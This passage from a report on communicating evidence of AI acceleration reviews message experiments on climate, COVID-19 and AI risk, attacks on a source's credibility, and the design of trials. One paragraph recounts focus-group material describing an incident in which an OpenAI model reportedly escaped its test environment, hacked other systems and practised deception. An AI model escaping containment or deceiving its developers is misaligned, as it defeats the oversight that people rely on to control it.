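Van Boven and Sherman, who had earlier studied party labels in climate policy, developed the bipartisan message with Guilherme Ramos. It described the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law and its climate measures, and included one video of the Republican senator Rob Portman and one of President Biden. Participants then read that this bipartisan coalition and nonpartisan experts were encouraging Americans to advocate for climate action.

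Democrats' scores on public awareness rose by 6 points and Republicans' fell by 3, so the gap nearly doubled. The Republican drop alone could easily be chance, but the estimated effects on Republicans were negative on all four indexes, and their 5-point drop on lifestyle changes was just statistically significant. In the COVID-19 experiments, by contrast, coalitions kept liberals and conservatives closer together than single-party proposers did.

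The results may differ because the coalition in the COVID-19 experiments proposed a plan for a new problem, while this one asked people to become climate advocates, a request most Republicans probably associated with Democrats by then. Biden's video may also have influenced Republicans more than Portman's. A coalition of politicians who agree on evidence about AI would not be asking for activism, but its organizers should still expect audiences to focus on the most famous member.

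The last row of the table bears on solution aversion. It shows the effects of a video explaining a ban on new combustion-engine cars by 2030, a carbon tax that would fund cash payments to all American adults, and a green infrastructure programme. Democrats who saw it became more willing to spread awareness of climate change. Republicans' scores fell on all four indexes, though none of the falls was statistically significant on its own. The gap between the parties on public awareness widened by 9 points, which is more than the margin of error. However, the best and worst results among 17 messages tend to look more extreme than they really are. The result fits the idea that unwelcome solutions divide people, but the study can't show whether Republicans also came to doubt the science.

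On the public-awareness index, all 17 messages moved Democrats further than Republicans, with the smallest difference, 1 point, for the purity message. All the comparisons share the same control groups, so an unusually low score among control-group Democrats, or an unusually high one among control-group Republicans, could have exaggerated the pattern. But a climate message chosen for its average effect on advocacy will probably widen the gap between the parties. The message with the largest average effect on public awareness described past successes of collective action and the friendships people make through it. It raised scores by 9 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans.

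Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back after two weeks. Only 25% returned, and the researchers found no difference in advocacy between any message group and the control group. With so few people left, they could have missed a lasting effect. The people who returned were also nine years younger on average than the original sample. The study therefore can't show whether five minutes of moral reframing has any effect two weeks later, but earlier trials of other messages suggest that much of any effect would fade.

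Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an earlier megastudy that did measure belief. The study tested 11 interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, and climate beliefs were one of its four outcomes. The paper, in Science Advances, reports that the most effective intervention strengthened belief by about 2%. Different interventions worked best for different outcomes, and Goldwert told The Stanford Daily that "you have to be specific about what exactly you're trying to change." According to Goldwert and colleagues, none of the interventions got people to do more of an effortful tree-planting task.

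### Tests of messages about AI

Advocates who want the public to press for AI safety have also begun testing messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI to mobilize people. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

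The study used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average. A message's score rises when people pick it as most likely to make them act and falls when they pick it as least likely.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives, then link these to rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

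That is a reasonable finding about what people care about, but the method only ranks messages against each other. One message would come first and another last even if all 18, or none, made respondents eager to sign a petition. The study had no control group that saw no message. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the whole theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored so low that the theme's average rose to zero without it.

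None of the six themes was evidence that AI is speeding up, and the researchers didn't ask what people believed about the pace of AI. A Republican and a Democrat could both choose the message about jobs while one thinks AI research is accelerating and the other thinks the companies are exaggerating. So we can't tell from a theme's appeal whether it would narrow a partisan gap in beliefs about that pace.

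Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, struggle to relate to dangers nobody has experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. The point about growth matters most for AI acceleration. If the length of task that AI systems can complete starts at one hour and doubles every four months, it reaches eight hours after one year and 64 after two. Many people would guess about 15 hours after two years, because they add seven hours a year instead of multiplying by eight. Communicators can help by giving the figure for each year, as long as they make clear that nobody knows whether the doubling will continue.

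The campaign they propose could also divide people by party. The Seismic Foundation used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to identify the groups easiest to mobilize. One, which it calls the World Guardians, leans socially progressive, worries more than average about climate change and is the group most likely to say that AI has too little regulation. Mobilizing such people first might work, but if the most visible people worried about AI also march about climate change, conservatives will have reason to associate worry about AI with the other side.

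Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups that the research firm ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The firm concluded that one script in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. The script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to recent incidents and future catastrophes, and ended with specific regulations.

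In the July script, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect, and that people no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering.

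The two rounds are weak evidence that the incident made the difference, because the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The firm doesn't report its scores, number of participants or sponsor. It compared its script with one for "techno-optimism" that it says contained many weak arguments. Participants also reacted in a room with other people, who could have swayed them.

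Conservatives' reaction to the executives is still relevant because it matches the suspicion that company leaders attract for other reasons. The Hugging Face account, however, could mislead people if used as evidence of AI acceleration. It shows that an AI system did something dangerous that its developers hadn't intended, which can happen whether or not AI research is speeding up.

Engagious also found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, than the general idea of "more regulation." As with the COVID-19 lockdown plans, however, support for a policy doesn't show what people believe about the risk.

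### One finding in three frames

The following invented example shows what a frame adds to evidence. A neutral announcement might read:

> An AI company reports that AI systems did about a quarter of its research work this summer with little human supervision, up from almost none in the spring. The company decided what to count. Independent researchers can't yet tell whether its research has sped up.

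A writer who wants to interest people concerned about national security might add:

> Other countries are working on the same technology. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, so Americans need to know who is ahead.

The added sentences contain two new claims, that other countries are close enough to compete and that a lead would grow, which is the forecast experts disagree about most. The frame would probably appeal to the conservatives in the Engagious groups, who were more worried than liberals about China getting control of AI chips, and to the Trump voters who responded to messages about weapons. But it also suggests that the remedy is to move faster. Some conservative men in those groups feared that if the United States regulated itself, China would remain unrestricted. People who want AI development to slow down may see the announcement as propaganda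 for an arms race and doubt the company's figure, as supporters of gun control doubted the figures on break-ins.

A worker-protection frame might continue the neutral text differently:

> The first people affected are skilled researchers and programmers. If AI can take over their work, other office jobs may follow, and workers need time to prepare.

This version of the announcement presents AI doing a share of tasks as a threat to jobs, but researchers whose AI tools do a quarter of their work may run more experiments instead. Extending the claim from AI research to other offices is also a guess, since a company's own engineers are unusually good at using its tools and checking their output. Jobs did best of all the themes in the October 2025 test, so this version would probably hold people's attention. It may put off business owners who expect a call for new labour rules to follow. That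 risk could be smaller than it looks, because Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Those attitudes disappoint campaigners, but they may help keep the evidence from becoming a party matter.

A version for families might say:

> A child who starts school this year will leave it in a world shaped by AI. Parents should know how quickly that world is coming.

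This frame adds the least information and the most emotion. The company's figure doesn't concern children, and many readers will think of the chatbots that news stories have linked to teenagers' suicides, which are a separate problem. People in both parties worry about children's safety, and even respondents without children ranked those messages second, so few would be put off at first. But a parent who later realizes that the message appealed to her fear for her child to present a figure about research labs may feel manipulated and discount the next announcement, however good its evidence. Parents who are content with how their children use AI may decide sooner that the warning isn't meant for them.

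It would be tempting to send each version to the audience it suits, but people can compare them. A screenshot of the same scientists warning Republicans about China and Democrats about jobs would be an easy way to discredit both messages. One text for everyone avoids this. It would keep the three neutral sentences word for word and then add:

If AI speeds up research, governments, employers and families will have less time to adjust. Among people who take this evidence seriously, some want limits on AI development, and others want the United States to build faster and invest in defences.

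This version still frames the evidence, because it explains why the evidence matters. But its prediction is conditional, and it names consequences that concern officials, workers and parents without ranking them. It also borrows from the geoengineering experiment by showing readers on either side that they could accept the evidence and still favour a remedy they like. It will probably move fewer people to sign a petition than a message about their jobs would. That loss is acceptable for evidence this early, because the message is meant to let people judge the finding before anyone asks them to act on it.

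## Preparing for attacks on the message and its source

Opponents will attack even a carefully neutral announcement. In most of the trials described so far, people read one message and answered questions before anyone could contradict it. Outside a survey, people may hear from a critic before or after they see the announcement. The critic can stress how uncertain the evidence is or question the people who present it. Researchers have tested both kinds of attack and some ways to prepare for them.

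### Stressing the uncertainty

Politicization means stressing the uncertainty that all science contains to cast doubt on whether scientists agree. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, point out that it need not involve falsehood or come from a politician. It usually differs from honest doubt in its purpose, which audiences can't see.

The experiment included 2,484 Americans. Half read about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock with pressurized fluid, and half about carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite tubes that can help turn sunlight into electricity. Some participants learned only that a study in a leading journal had reached a favourable conclusion. Others also read that politics nearly always colours scientific work and that many people therefore don't know what to believe. Two more groups read, in addition, that scientists agreed and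 that politics should not colour the assessment. One group read this before the statement about politics, as a warning, and the other read it after, as a correction. A final group got the correction and knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions.

| What participants read | Support fracking | Support nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
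| Finding with politicization | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding with politicization | 95% | 95% |
| Finding with politicization, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, by people who had to justify their opinions | 85% | 76% |

Politicization cancelled the finding's effect and pushed support below the level among people who had read nothing. The warning restored all of the lost support. The correction mostly returned people to where they would have been with no information, unless they expected to have to explain themselves.

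These effects are much larger than any in the climate trials. Most participants knew little about either technology, and people without information tend to choose the middle of the scale, so a modest push can move them into the range counted as support. Bolsen and Druckman acknowledge both points. The warning also told people that a consensus of scientists favoured the technology. The researchers later told those participants that the existence of such a consensus was debatable. A communicator couldn't honestly use that warning, and its success is weak evidence of how a more cautious one would do.

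### Politicization and climate change

The same researchers got a very different result on climate change, which Americans had argued about for years. Bolsen and Druckman's *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus* reports a July 2014 survey of 1,329 people. The consensus message cited a report by 300 experts, reviewed by the National Academy of Sciences and by agencies with representatives from oil companies. The politicized version added that advocates use evidence selectively and that some people see too much uncertainty about the human role.

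The researchers also asked 11 factual questions about politics, science and energy, and used the answers to divide each party into better-informed and less-informed halves. The table gives the share who thought most scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, calculated from the published coefficients.

| What participants read | All partisans | Less-informed Democrats | Less-informed Republicans | Better-informed Democrats | Better-informed Republicans |
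|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 53% | 60% | 24% | 71% | 42% |
| Consensus message | 71% | 83% | 55% | 80% | 62% |
| Politicized message | 55% | 50% | 44% | 90% | 38% |
| Warning, then politicized message | 59% | 51% | 30% | 79% | 58% |
| Politicized message, then correction | 55% | 51% | 35% | 75% | 51% |

The consensus message raised perceived agreement by 18 points, and politicization removed 16 of them. Neither the warning nor the correction reliably restored the gain. Better-informed Democrats were the only group in which politicization didn't weaken the message, perhaps because it provoked them to argue back. Each figure for a party group rests on only about 35 to 57 people, so any one of them could easily be off by 15 points. The warning may have helped better-informed Republicans, whose figure was 20 points higher with it, but a difference in one group out of four is weak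 evidence.

Without a message, better-informed Democrats and Republicans were 1.6 points apart on a seven-point scale of belief that humans cause climate change. The gap was 2.3 points after the consensus message and 2.4 after the politicized one, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points on each increase. Pooled trials of undisputed consensus messages found a much weaker tendency for the gap to widen, so the small groups here probably exaggerate it. Still, an attack that leaves Democrats unmoved and stops Republicans from learning what scientists think will tend to divide them.

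Few people have settled views on AI acceleration, so opinion about it is closer to opinion about nanotubes than about the climate. That is a reason to prepare people early for attacks. But climate scientists had a consensus to defend, whereas experts are unsure how much AI speeds up AI research. A critic who points out this uncertainty is often right, and warning people against such critics would mislead them. Communicators would be safer stating the uncertainty themselves, with numbers where they have them, so that critics have less to expose.

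### How inoculation works

Some attacks do mislead people, and for these psychologists have developed a more specific defence. Inoculation borrows its logic from vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can resist the real one. It has four steps:

1. The communicator states the finding.
2. The communicator warns people that someone may try to mislead them about it.
3. The communicator describes the misleading argument briefly and explains what is wrong with it.
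4. When people meet the full argument later, they recognize it and already have a reply.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports the first test of this method on climate change. Van der Linden and colleagues first asked 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science. The most familiar and most convincing was that scientists don't agree. The team therefore used a real example of that argument, a petition supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who reject the evidence of catastrophic warming.

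They then recruited 2,167 people online and asked them, before and after the messages, what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Some people saw the 97% message, some saw the petition, and some saw both. Two other groups read a warning between the message and the petition. The general version said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree. The detailed version added that fewer than 1% of the petition's signatories had a background in climate or atmospheric science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

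| Change in estimated agreement, in points | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% message | +19.7 | +15.8 | +23.0 |
| Petition | −9.0 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| 97% message, then petition | −0.5 | +0.6 | −8.0 |
| 97% message, general warning, then petition | +6.5 | +4.5 | +6.9 |
| 97% message, detailed warning, then petition | +12.7 | +11.1 | +10.8 |

The petition cancelled the message's effect. The general warning preserved a third of it, and the detailed warning nearly two-thirds. Without a warning, Republicans who saw both the message and the petition ended up about 9 points further from Democrats than they had started. With either warning, the two parties moved by similar amounts. If the groups were equal in size, each contained only about 65 Republicans, so the 9-point figure could be several points too high or too low.

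In the experiment, the messages protected people's beliefs about what scientists think, but had no notable effect on whether people thought climate change was happening or how much they worried about it. Participants also saw the petition within minutes of a warning written specifically to refute it. Outside an experiment, communicators have to guess which attack is coming, and it may not come for weeks.

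### Mixed replications

Williams and Bond's preregistered replication of *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, with 792 people, had less encouraging results. Inoculation before the misinformation raised perceived agreement among scientists, but it countered the misinformation no better than the consensus message alone did. The original warnings also repeated that scientists agree, so some of their effect may have come from people reading the same claim twice.

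In *Combatting climate change misinformation*, Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020) did reproduce the original effect in a preregistered experiment that delayed the attack for a week. The effect of the consensus message partly faded, while the protection from inoculation held steady. One of the three researchers had led the original study, so the independent failure to replicate it matters more, though this doesn't make the new result wrong.

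Another approach teaches people to recognize a misleading technique instead of refuting one claim. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, reported that this reduced the influence of climate misinformation. Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated an experiment on false experts, people who speak publicly about climate science without expertise in it, and could not replicate the findings. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test, in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They tried six strategies on 6,816 people and found almost no evidence that any of them gave protection.

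Inoculation therefore seems most likely to help when the warning refutes the specific argument people later encounter. General advice to beware of manipulation has much weaker support, which favours a short answer to a known attack over a lecture on propaganda.

### Does a warning breed distrust?

Warning people to expect deception might make them doubt everything, including accurate news. Two experiments suggest that their suspicion can be selective. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) inoculated people against dubious experts on climate change and GM food, then let them choose what to read. Participants clicked on fewer unreliable headlines, which made their reading more reliable overall, but they did not seek out a greater number of reliable ones.

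O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, tested 521 people on a simulated social media site. They warned participants about extreme portrayals of climate change, and participants then saw such posts, but not other posts, as more manipulative (d = 0.68). Political leaning made no difference. The result should also worry anyone who publicizes a risk, because audiences can learn to spot alarmism as well as denial. If a message about AI acceleration implies that disaster is months away, a critic could fairly inoculate people against it.

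The evidence covers only short periods. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants, but 35 of those studies measured effects immediately, so they can't show whether a year of warnings would make people cynical. In politics, a warning about "politically motivated groups" may also sound like an insult to the listener's own side. On AI, where many critics make reasonable points, communicators should describe the faulty argument and say nothing about the character of the people who use it.

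### Losing trust by taking sides

Sources sometimes make themselves easier to attack. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In a large preregistered experiment, Zhang (2023), *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, randomly assigned some participants to learn about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not, and they requested substantially fewer *Nature* articles about how well the vaccines worked when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less.

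Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, and most of the increases were not statistically significant. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's view of either candidate, so the journal lost readers for its vaccine evidence without doing much to help the candidate it supported. An endorsement is the most openly partisan thing a journal can do, so a policy recommendation would probably do less harm. But the harm from the endorsement extended to an unrelated subject and to scientists who had endorsed nobody.

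Critics can also find evidence of bias when an institution has said nothing. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science*, found from public records that less than 10% of scientists' donations to federal candidates and parties have gone to Republicans in recent years. Before 2000, the donations were more evenly split. Donors are not typical of all scientists, and a scientist's politics don't make her measurements wrong. But the charge that scientists lean to one side has a factual basis, so a warning can't refute it. Including conservative scientists on a panel would answer it better.

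### When official bodies disagree

An official source can also lose standing because the government changes. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, published its own vaccine schedule. It recommended COVID-19 vaccines for all children from 6 to 23 months old, although the CDC had stopped recommending them routinely for healthy children. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of vaccines it recommends for every child, while the academy kept a longer list.

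Telling parents to follow the experts doesn't help when expert bodies contradict each other. A parent then has to decide which body to believe, and party is an easy shortcut because a Republican administration runs one of them, the CDC. Some Democrats who defended the CDC during the pandemic now have a reason to doubt it, and some Republicans who distrusted it have a reason to listen again.

A government AI institute could go through the same reversal. If a message about AI acceleration depends on that institute's word, half the audience may stop believing it after an election. Communicators can protect the evidence by having a university or an independent evaluator repeat the measurement, and by publishing the methods in enough detail for others to check it. This takes time and money, and the two bodies may get different results, in which case communicators should report both.

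### An attack built from true facts

An attack on a source can work even when every statement in it is accurate. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade them of the consensus among academic economists without making anything up.

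Before the conversation, one group saw no information. A second read that AI systems may still have biases despite efforts to balance them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The fourth read the same, plus facts about Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT. Republicans learned of his donations to Democrats and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned of his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump. All the facts and photos were genuine.

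| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Bias toward the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure is 16% to 40%. The share who abandoned their misconception altogether fell from 34% to 22%. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties could be due to chance. People who had read the strongest version wrote more and argued back more, as we would expect if they were defending their side.

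The general warning about bias had practically no effect. This suggests that people presenting AI evidence can acknowledge a source's limits with little loss of influence, whereas a claim that the source works for the other party reduces its influence by about a quarter. The experiment involved a single conversation about economics with one chatbot, so the results may not apply to scientists. But a critic could easily assemble similar true facts about a researcher's donations or an evaluator's funders, and could choose different facts for each party.

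### Separating the finding from the demand

Given these results, the most important choice in publishing evidence of AI acceleration is whether to attach a policy demand. An announcement that AI is speeding up its own development and that Congress must therefore license large models gives critics a motive to attack. It also makes people who dislike licensing more likely to doubt the finding, an effect called solution aversion. A separate report on the finding gives critics less to attack, and people with opposite views on regulation can cite it.

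The evidence for separating findings from policy proposals is suggestive rather than strong. *Nature* endorsed a candidate, which goes far beyond proposing a policy, and the experts who proposed lockdowns in the seven-country experiment kept the support of both sides. Separation also delays proposals, which matters if AI is improving quickly. If the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it will nearly triple while scientists wait six months after publishing a finding to propose anything. Officials who receive a finding with no request may do nothing, and public attention may have moved on by the time the request comes.

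Waiting to propose policy can also look like concealment. If a researcher says she is only reporting the facts and a journalist then finds that she has spent months drafting a bill, she will look worse than if she had disclosed the work. She doesn't need to hide her opinion. Scientists can publish the measurements in one document and policy advocates can publish proposals in another, even on the same day, with different people presenting each. Some journalists will merge the two anyway, but readers will be able to check that the finding doesn't depend on the proposal.

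Policies that collect more information, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, need the least delay, because people who doubt the evidence have as much reason to want them as people who believe it. If new evidence pointed to a danger only weeks away, the case for separating the evidence from a request for action would be much weaker, and a communicator might reasonably accept a wider partisan gap for the sake of speed.

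### Disclosing interests and naming a test

A report on AI acceleration should disclose its funders, its researchers' employers and any help from AI companies, even though this gives critics material and the chatbot experiment shows that accurate material can hurt. None of these experiments compared a source that disclosed an interest with one whose critic exposed it, so the claim that it is better to disclose first is a judgement. But funders and employers are usually easy to discover, and a source that hid them would face attacks on both the interest and the secrecy. Researchers need not disclose how they vote, because that doesn't show who could benefit from the result.

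Researchers can also state in advance what would count against their claim. For a company's report that AI has sped up its research, they might write:

> We will withdraw this claim if an outside audit by next September finds that the company's researchers complete similar projects no faster with AI tools than without them.

With a sentence like this, readers know what result would settle the question and when to expect it, even if a critic is right that nobody knows the answer yet. The sentence may also encourage them to judge the evidence for themselves. In the fracking and nanotube experiments, people who expected to justify their opinions responded far better to a correction, but readers of an announcement won't be asked to justify theirs.

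The researchers have to be willing to withdraw their claim if the audit does not support it. That withdrawal could be a mistake that opponents quote for years, because the audit may be too small to detect a real speed-up or the company may have changed how it counts projects. A vague test would avoid this risk but would not be convincing. The researchers can reduce the risk by stating beforehand how large an effect the audit could detect, and that an inconclusive result would leave the claim unproven, not refuted. Agreeing on these terms takes time, especially if the company has to cooperate.

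### Answering the likeliest attacks

Critics are likely to say that AI companies exaggerate for investors, that they want rules that shut out smaller rivals, or that publicity about AI's dangers helps China. Communicators should first ask a sample of the public which arguments they have heard and find convincing, as van der Linden and colleagues did. Answering an attack that few people know about would spread it, but a common one left unanswered can weaken the message, as the petition did. Even a good answer takes space from the evidence, so an announcement has room for only one or two. The rest can go on a page of questions and answers.

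The charge of hype is partly true, and whether a communicator can rebut it depends on where the evidence comes from. If an independent evaluator has repeated the measurement, the announcement could say:

> Some people will say that AI companies publish such figures to impress investors, and the companies do have that interest. Researchers with no stake in this company ran the same test and got a similar result.

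If nobody outside the company has checked the figure, the announcement should say so, because otherwise the last sentence would be false and the critics would be right to object.

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. A scientist accused of aiding it can truthfully reply that her finding proposes no rule, but only if she and her funders aren't campaigning for one. A company that publishes alarming figures while lobbying for expensive licences can't give this reply. Its figures may still be accurate, and its best response is to let outsiders examine them.

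The claim about China can mean that publication gives away technical secrets or that it will persuade Americans to slow down while China carries on. A company's overall share of AI-assisted research reveals little about how to copy its systems, but a detailed account of its methods might, so researchers should check before they deny giving away secrets. Communicators can answer the fear of a slowdown by pointing out that people who want the United States to move faster also need to know how fast AI is improving. This answer is honest if the communicators' group includes such people. An organization whose main purpose is to pause AI development would have to admit that its critics are right about its aim and defend the pause on its merits.

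## Testing whether a message narrows the gap

Most of the evidence about speakers, frames and replies to critics comes from trials on other subjects, but a team can test its own announcement about AI acceleration before publishing it. Researchers have usually designed message trials to test whether a text persuades people on average. Testing whether it narrows the partisan gap requires a different comparison and far more participants.

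### The comparison to make

The team recruits equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Within each party, it randomly assigns people to read either the announcement or an unrelated text of similar length, then asks everyone the same questions. It then calculates the change in the gap:

change in gap = (Democrats − Republicans, with the message) − (Democrats − Republicans, without it)

In the opening section's example, a message raised agreement from 70% to 72% among Democrats and from 40% to 46% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties changed by (72 − 46) − (70 − 40) = −4 points. Subtracting the message's effect on Republicans (6 points) from its effect on Democrats (2 points) gives the same answer. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction, because the effect of the message depends on party.

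Researchers should publish each party's average belief before and after the message. A post on the blog Cultural Cognition criticized a consensus study for reporting a "larger" effect on Republicans without giving these four averages. Readers couldn't tell whether the parties had moved meaningfully closer.

The group that reads the unrelated text matters because people's answers can change without any message. In the 2015 consensus experiment, the median belief that climate change is happening started at 81 out of 100. According to *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, it rose to 86 both among people who saw the 97% message and among people who read unrelated news.

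One more group should read only a critic's text, and another should read the announcement and then the critic's text. A message about the scientific consensus on climate change lost nearly all its effect when people also saw a misleading petition, and an announcement about AI will have critics too. The team will be tempted to write a weak criticism, so it would do better to ask a real critic to write the text.

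Everyone should answer the questions again about a month later. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link*, questioned people again a week after a consensus message about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement were still higher, but the researchers found no effect on attitudes to the vaccines at either point. A follow-up that measured only these estimates would have made the message look like a lasting success.

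Separate questions should cover the evidence and policy. One might be whether AI tools have made AI research faster, slower or no different over the past year, and how sure people are of their answer. Another might be whether government should limit how fast companies develop more capable AI. If the parties move closer on the first question and stay apart on the second, the announcement has worked.

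### How many people it takes

Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains how to calculate the sample size. Let N be the total number of people, split evenly between the two parties, with half of each party reading the message, and let σ be the standard deviation of their answers.

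1. To estimate the average effect, the team subtracts one average from another, each based on N/2 people. The standard error of the difference is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
2. To estimate the change in the gap, the team combines four averages, each based on N/4 people. The standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, which is twice as large.
3. A two-sided 5% test calls an estimate significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.
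4. If d is the effect in standard deviations, σ equals 1. For the average effect, d = 2.8 × 2/√N, so N = (5.6/d)². For the change in the gap, d = 2.8 × 4/√N, so N = (11.2/d)².

| What the trial should detect | Calculation | Total sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.1 | (5.6/0.1)² | about 3,100 |
| Difference of 0.1 between the parties' effects | (11.2/0.1)² | about 12,500 |
| Difference of 0.05 between the parties' effects | (11.2/0.05)² | about 50,000 |

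On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.1 changes the gap by about 5 percentage points and 0.05 by about 2.5. The last row is the most realistic for a consensus message, because pooled climate trials found a difference of about 0.05 between liberals and conservatives, though in the wrong direction. That row needs 16 times the sample of the first because the difference is half the size of the average effect and its standard error is twice as large.

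The multiple of 16 does not always apply. If a message moved Republicans by 0.2 and Democrats not at all, the average effect would be 0.1 and the difference between the parties 0.2, and a trial of about 3,100 people could detect either. A team that expects its message to work on only one party can therefore run a smaller trial, but few of the messages described so far worked that way.

A trial that is too small can also exaggerate a message's effect. With 3,100 people and a true difference of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.07, and only about one trial in ten would find a significant difference. A significant estimate would have to be at least 0.14, nearly three times the true difference. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see a few trials in which a message seems to close much of the gap, and replications will then fail.

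These samples cover only two groups, one that reads the message and one that doesn't. If the team adds the two groups that read a critic's text and wants to measure the change in the gap separately with and without the critic, it needs 25,000 people instead of 12,500. If it only wants the average of the two situations, 12,500 people spread over the four groups are enough. People who lean to neither party don't count towards these totals.

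Dropouts raise the required sample again. In the chatbot trial on party expectations, 82% of participants answered a follow-up at least four weeks later. At that rate, the team would need to recruit about 15,300 people to finish with 12,500. In the large test of 17 climate messages, only 25% returned after two weeks, which would raise the starting number to 50,000. The team should also check whether people who read the message dropped out more often than the others, especially in one party.

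### Cheaper designs

A trial needs fewer people if it also asks for their views before the message. If r is the correlation between the first and second answers, the required sample shrinks to roughly 1 − r² of its original size. At the correlation of 0.64 that Annenberg found between its two polls, the sample of 12,500 would fall to about 7,400.

Asking the outcome questions before showing people a message can change how they respond to it. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler reran six earlier experiments on 13,163 Americans, randomly varying whether people answered the outcome questions beforehand (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, 2025). Asking first made the effects slightly smaller on average. One experiment measured how the partisan gap changed after some people read that Democrats tended to favour importing prescription drugs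 from Canada and Republicans to oppose it. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias.

That is reassuring, though none of the six experiments tested a consensus message. In the trial about medical cannabis, *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, the earlier questions changed the messages' effects even though people had answered them a week before. If the team asks only a random half of the sample first, it can check whether the message changes the gap similarly in both halves. Asking first is also less useful if it drives participants away, because the promised gain assumes that the sample stays the same size, according to *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design*.

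Another way to save money is to show each person both texts, in random order, and ask questions after each. But people who read the announcement first still remember it after reading the unrelated text. Suppose the announcement raises belief by 0.10, and these people keep half of that increase after the unrelated text. Their second answers are then 0.05 too high, so the second round shows an effect of only 0.05. Averaging the two rounds gives 0.075.

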